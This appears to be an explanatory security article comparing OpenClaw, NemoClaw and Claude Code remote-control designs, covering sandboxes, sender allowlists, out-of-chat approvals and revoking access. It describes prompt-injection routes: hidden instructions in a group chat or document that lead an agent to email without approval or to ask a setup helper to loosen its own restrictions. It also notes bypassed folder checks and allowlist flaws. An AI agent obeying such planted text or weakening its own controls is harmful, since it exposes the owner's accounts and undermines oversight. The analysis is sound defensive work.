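The tool rules control which tools the agent has, and the sandbox controls where they run. OpenClaw offers three settings: no sandbox, a sandbox for every session, or a sandbox for every session except the main one. Direct messages share the main session by default, so under the third setting, commands from an approved friend would run directly on the owner's computer, while commands from a group would run in the sandbox. An owner who chooses this setting should therefore also separate direct messages from the main session.

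Tools in the sandbox start with their own working folder and can't see the agent's usual files. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* explains how an owner can add the agent's folder, with either read-only or read-and-write access. OpenClaw refuses to add some sensitive folders, such as the one that holds SSH keys, although Nayak's July demonstration included a way around an earlier version of that check. An "elevated" mode lets listed people run commands outside the sandbox. If the agent hands work to another agent, the owner can require the second agent to be in a sandbox too, and the work fails if it isn't.

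A sandbox limits the damage from a bad command, whether it came from a stranger, a hidden instruction or the model's own mistake, but it doesn't protect the accounts the owner connects to it. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* gave away the contents of their mailboxes even though they ran on isolated virtual machines.

OpenClaw's developers recommend separate gateways for people who don't trust each other. These can run under separate accounts on one computer or on separate computers. A separate account is cheaper, but it protects less if the file permissions are loose. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, warns that OpenClaw stores login credentials in unencrypted files and that other users of the same computer may be able to read its data folder. A second computer avoids this problem, but an agent running there can't find last month's invoice unless somebody copies it over,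 and many people installed the agent to avoid such tasks.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw is a ready-made version of this approach that runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox and controls its network connections. According to NVIDIA's *What's the best way to let an operator chat* (2026), the agent holds only a placeholder for the bot token, and a separate program inserts the real token as messages leave. Tricking the agent into sending out its settings file should therefore not reveal the token. NemoClaw does much less about the chat itself. NVIDIA's *OpenClaw Security Controls Beyond NemoClaw's Scope* states that NemoClaw leaves all application-level security to OpenClaw, including checks on who may message the agent.

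### A confirmation outside the chat

Jin and colleagues list taking irreversible actions without confirmation among the ways OpenClaw can do harm. The owner needs to confirm these actions outside the chat, because someone who has broken into the owner's account can approve any request sent there.

NemoClaw separates orders from approvals. The owner gives orders through Telegram, but when the agent tries to contact a website or service that isn't on its list of allowed destinations, the request appears on a separate terminal screen (NVIDIA, 2026). Someone who has taken over only the Telegram account can't approve it. But the screen covers only network destinations, so deleting a folder wouldn't trigger a request. The default list already includes GitHub and Telegram, which an agent could use to send data out. According to NVIDIA, an approval also lasts for the whole session, so later requests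 to the same destination go through without new approval.

OpenClaw lets its owner require approval for shell commands and respond to the requests in a companion app, which has its own cryptographic key, instead of in the chat. Someone who remotely hijacks the owner's Telegram account could then instruct the agent but not approve its shell commands. A thief with the owner's unlocked phone might be able to do both if the app is on that phone. Claude Code users get a similar separation by leaving permission relay off and answering permission requests at the terminal.

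The confirmation also has to apply to the action the owner saw. When OpenClaw asks for approval to run a command on another paired computer, it stores the prepared command, and the gateway rejects any later change to the command, its folder or its session. If OpenClaw can't identify the one file an interpreter would run, it refuses the request.

All of this makes the agent slower and ties the owner to a second device. Confirming every action that way would defeat the purpose of controlling a computer by chat, so it is more practical to require confirmation only for a few actions, such as permanent deletion, payments, email to new recipients and changes to the allowlist. Some of these, such as deleting old invoices, can probably wait until the owner is back from holiday.

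### One household, three people

Suppose Maria sets up two agents, using the profiles that OpenClaw's developers suggest for personal and family use. Her personal agent accepts only her direct messages. It has all the tools and no sandbox, but she has to approve shell commands at the computer. The family agent is in a WhatsApp group and takes requests from her and Leo. It runs in a sandbox, and its only tool reads files from a folder of shared documents. Leo's friend Sam is also in the group but isn't on the agent's list of approved senders.

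| Request | Maria, in her direct chat | Leo, in the family group | Sam, in the family group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file | Yes, any file her account can open | Yes, but only in the shared folder | No, the agent doesn't respond |
| Send an email | Yes, from her mailbox and without a prompt | No, this agent has no email tool | No, the agent doesn't respond |
| Run a shell command | Yes, after she approves it at the computer | No, this agent has no shell | No, the agent doesn't respond |

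Sam can't ask for a file, but he can read the agent's reply when Leo asks for one. Maria should therefore put a document in the shared folder only if everyone in the group is allowed to see it.

Maria has the same limited tools as Leo when she writes in the group. She has to switch to her direct chat to send an email, which is inconvenient. But if Sam hides an instruction in the group conversation and Maria asks for a summary, the agent can at worst read the shared folder and post what it finds. A single agent with different tools for each sender could have produced the same table, but when Maria asked for the summary, Sam's instruction would have reached an agent with access to her mailbox and shell.

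The weakest part of this setup is the email cell in Maria's column. OpenClaw's command approvals apply to the shell, so they wouldn't catch an email that the agent sends through a separate tool. An instruction hidden in a document could therefore get the agent to send an email without approval. Maria could remove the email tool, limit it to writing drafts, or accept the risk.

### Three ways to control a computer from a phone

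Claude Code's Remote Control, which is also a research preview, does without the messaging platform. Anthropic's *Continue local sessions from any device with Remote Control* explains that it lets the user continue a session on their own computer from the Claude app or a browser. It differs from the other two designs in several ways:

| | OpenClaw | Claude Code Channels | Claude Code Remote Control |
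|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the commands | The chat platform | The chat platform | Anthropic |
| Runs | Permanently in the background | In sessions where the user switches it on | In a session already open on the computer |
| Connects through | About twenty chat services | Approved plug-ins | The Claude app or website |
| Company controls | A tool policy on the gateway | Whether staff can use it, and which plug-ins | Whether staff can use it |

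OpenClaw offers the most restrictions of the three, and its owner has to choose and combine them. It suits a household where several people want different things from an agent. It is also the easiest to set up badly, because a single gateway can connect many platforms, people and tools.

Channels has far fewer settings. According to Anthropic, during the preview it accepts only plug-ins that Anthropic has approved or those on a company's own list. This reduces the risk that somebody installs a bridge that never checks the sender. An administrator who wants no channels at all should leave the whole feature disabled, because an empty plug-in list still allows a developer option for local testing. People with individual subscriptions have no administrator, so they rely on the approved plug-ins and on having to switch channels on for each session. Channels doesn't suit the household, because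 everyone on the allowlist writes to the same session and can approve its actions if permission relay is on.

Remote Control passes messages between the phone and the computer through Anthropic's servers, and the computer makes only outgoing connections, according to the blog mejba.me. There is no bot token to steal or Telegram account to take over. The connection uses several short-lived credentials, each for one purpose, so a stolen credential would give a thief less access, for less time, than a bot token would.

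Anthropic already runs the model, so Remote Control removes one company from the route without adding another. But it also concentrates control in Anthropic, which could forge a command as Telegram can with a bot. Someone who breaks into the user's Claude account might be able to direct the session, and an outage at Anthropic could disable both Remote Control and the model. For someone who works alone and already uses Claude Code, Remote Control is probably still the safest of the three. It doesn't help someone who wants to use another company's model or run one at home.

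### Removing someone whose task is still running

Suppose Maria discovers at three o'clock that someone has been using Leo's account since two, and that Leo was still on her personal agent's allowlist from before she set up the family agent. She removes his ID, so the bridge rejects the intruder's next message. But the task the intruder started at half past two may still be copying files, even though removing a sender is supposed to end that person's authority over the computer.

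Several other things can also outlast the removal:

- OpenClaw keeps people approved by pairing separately from the allowlist in its configuration and merges the two, so Maria has to remove Leo's ID from both.
- Scheduled jobs continue after the chat that created them ends. Leo's account couldn't have created one, because he isn't an owner, but an intruder in Maria's own account could have.
- Instructions can remain in the agent's memory. Wang, Ba and colleagues (2026), in *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, warn that the effect of such text can last long after its source is gone.
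- A person may have a separate login to the gateway. GitLab lists a flaw that let someone with limited rights there change the allowlist permanently, so a person Maria had removed could have restored their own access.

The Trail of Bits audit found that OpenClaw's long-running tasks needed to recheck permissions. The software does this only in some places. When an agent asks to change the gateway's settings, OpenClaw rechecks the requester's authority just before making the change. But its strictest tool policy, which a company can impose on a gateway, takes effect only after a restart, and work that began under the old policy keeps it until then. An administrator who tightens that policy in an emergency therefore has to restart the gateway.

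Discord offers a neater way to remove someone's access. Instead of listing people individually, an owner can give access to everyone who can see a certain Discord channel. According to OpenClaw, the software then checks the sender's membership with Discord when it authorises a direct message, and treats the sender as unauthorised if the lookup fails. Removing a colleague from the channel therefore also removes their access to the agent. However, a fault at Discord can lock out everyone, and the lookup doesn't stop a task that has already begun.

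Ending every task automatically would also cause problems. If Leo had simply left the family group while the agent was moving photos to a new folder, stopping the move halfway could leave them split between two places. Pausing the task and asking Maria whether to continue would be better. If she suspects an intruder, she should stop the gateway first and sort out the photos later.

### One trusted user or a check on every action

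OpenClaw's developers argue that a personal agent needs one trusted user and a strict allowlist. They regard command approvals as a guard against mistakes, since OpenClaw can't predict everything a program will load once it runs. This approach is simple, which helps because Eykholt and colleagues found OpenClaw's layers of rules hard to work out. An owner who misreads three layers may be less secure than one who has a short allowlist and few tools.

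The opposing view is that the software should check authority each time the agent acts. Claude Code's default permissions follow this approach even for someone who works alone, and the findings of the Trail of Bits audit also support it. The argument is that hostile text can reach the agent after the allowlist's single check, even when only the owner can message the agent, as OpenClaw's developers themselves acknowledge.

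The disagreement is largely about how much of the task the owner's message determines. If the agent sets reminders and never reads anything from outside, the message determines nearly all of it, and with further checks Maria would mostly be confirming what she had just said. Her message determines much less when the agent reads her inbox and has a shell.

OpenClaw has moved partway towards the second view. Its strictest tool policy applies even to conversations the owner starts, and the software checks each permitted action just before running it, after any plug-in changes to the request. The policy is off unless someone sets it up. The agent's `gateway` tool can no longer change the configuration, but the agent can ask a setup helper to do so. With the default permissions, the helper makes permitted changes without a prompt. A hidden instruction in a task that Maria started could therefore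 lead her own agent to try to loosen its restrictions, and an allowlist with only her name on it wouldn't prevent that.

Tests so far cover only part of the question. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, which counts against relying on a person to check every action. Advisories show that some sender checks and sandbox rules failed and that the developers fixed them. OpenClaw's documentation recommends hardened settings, separate sessions and reading agents but gives no success rates for them. A direct test would send the same hostile emails to the same agent three times, protected first by an allowlist alone, then by tool limits, then by outside confirmation, and count how many emails did harm each time.

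Outside services could enforce some limits. OAuth, an established standard for letting an app use an account without its password, allows a mail provider to give an agent permission to read messages but not to send them. The provider then blocks any attempt by the agent to send. But it usually can't tell whether a request came from Maria or Leo, because the agent uses Maria's permission for both. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on the identity and authorisation of AI agents in 2026. OpenClaw's and Anthropic's guides to the controls described here don't refer to any standard from it, and each product defines senders, roles and approvals in its own way. A common standard would be most useful if it kept the requester's identity attached to a request through every agent and service that handles it.
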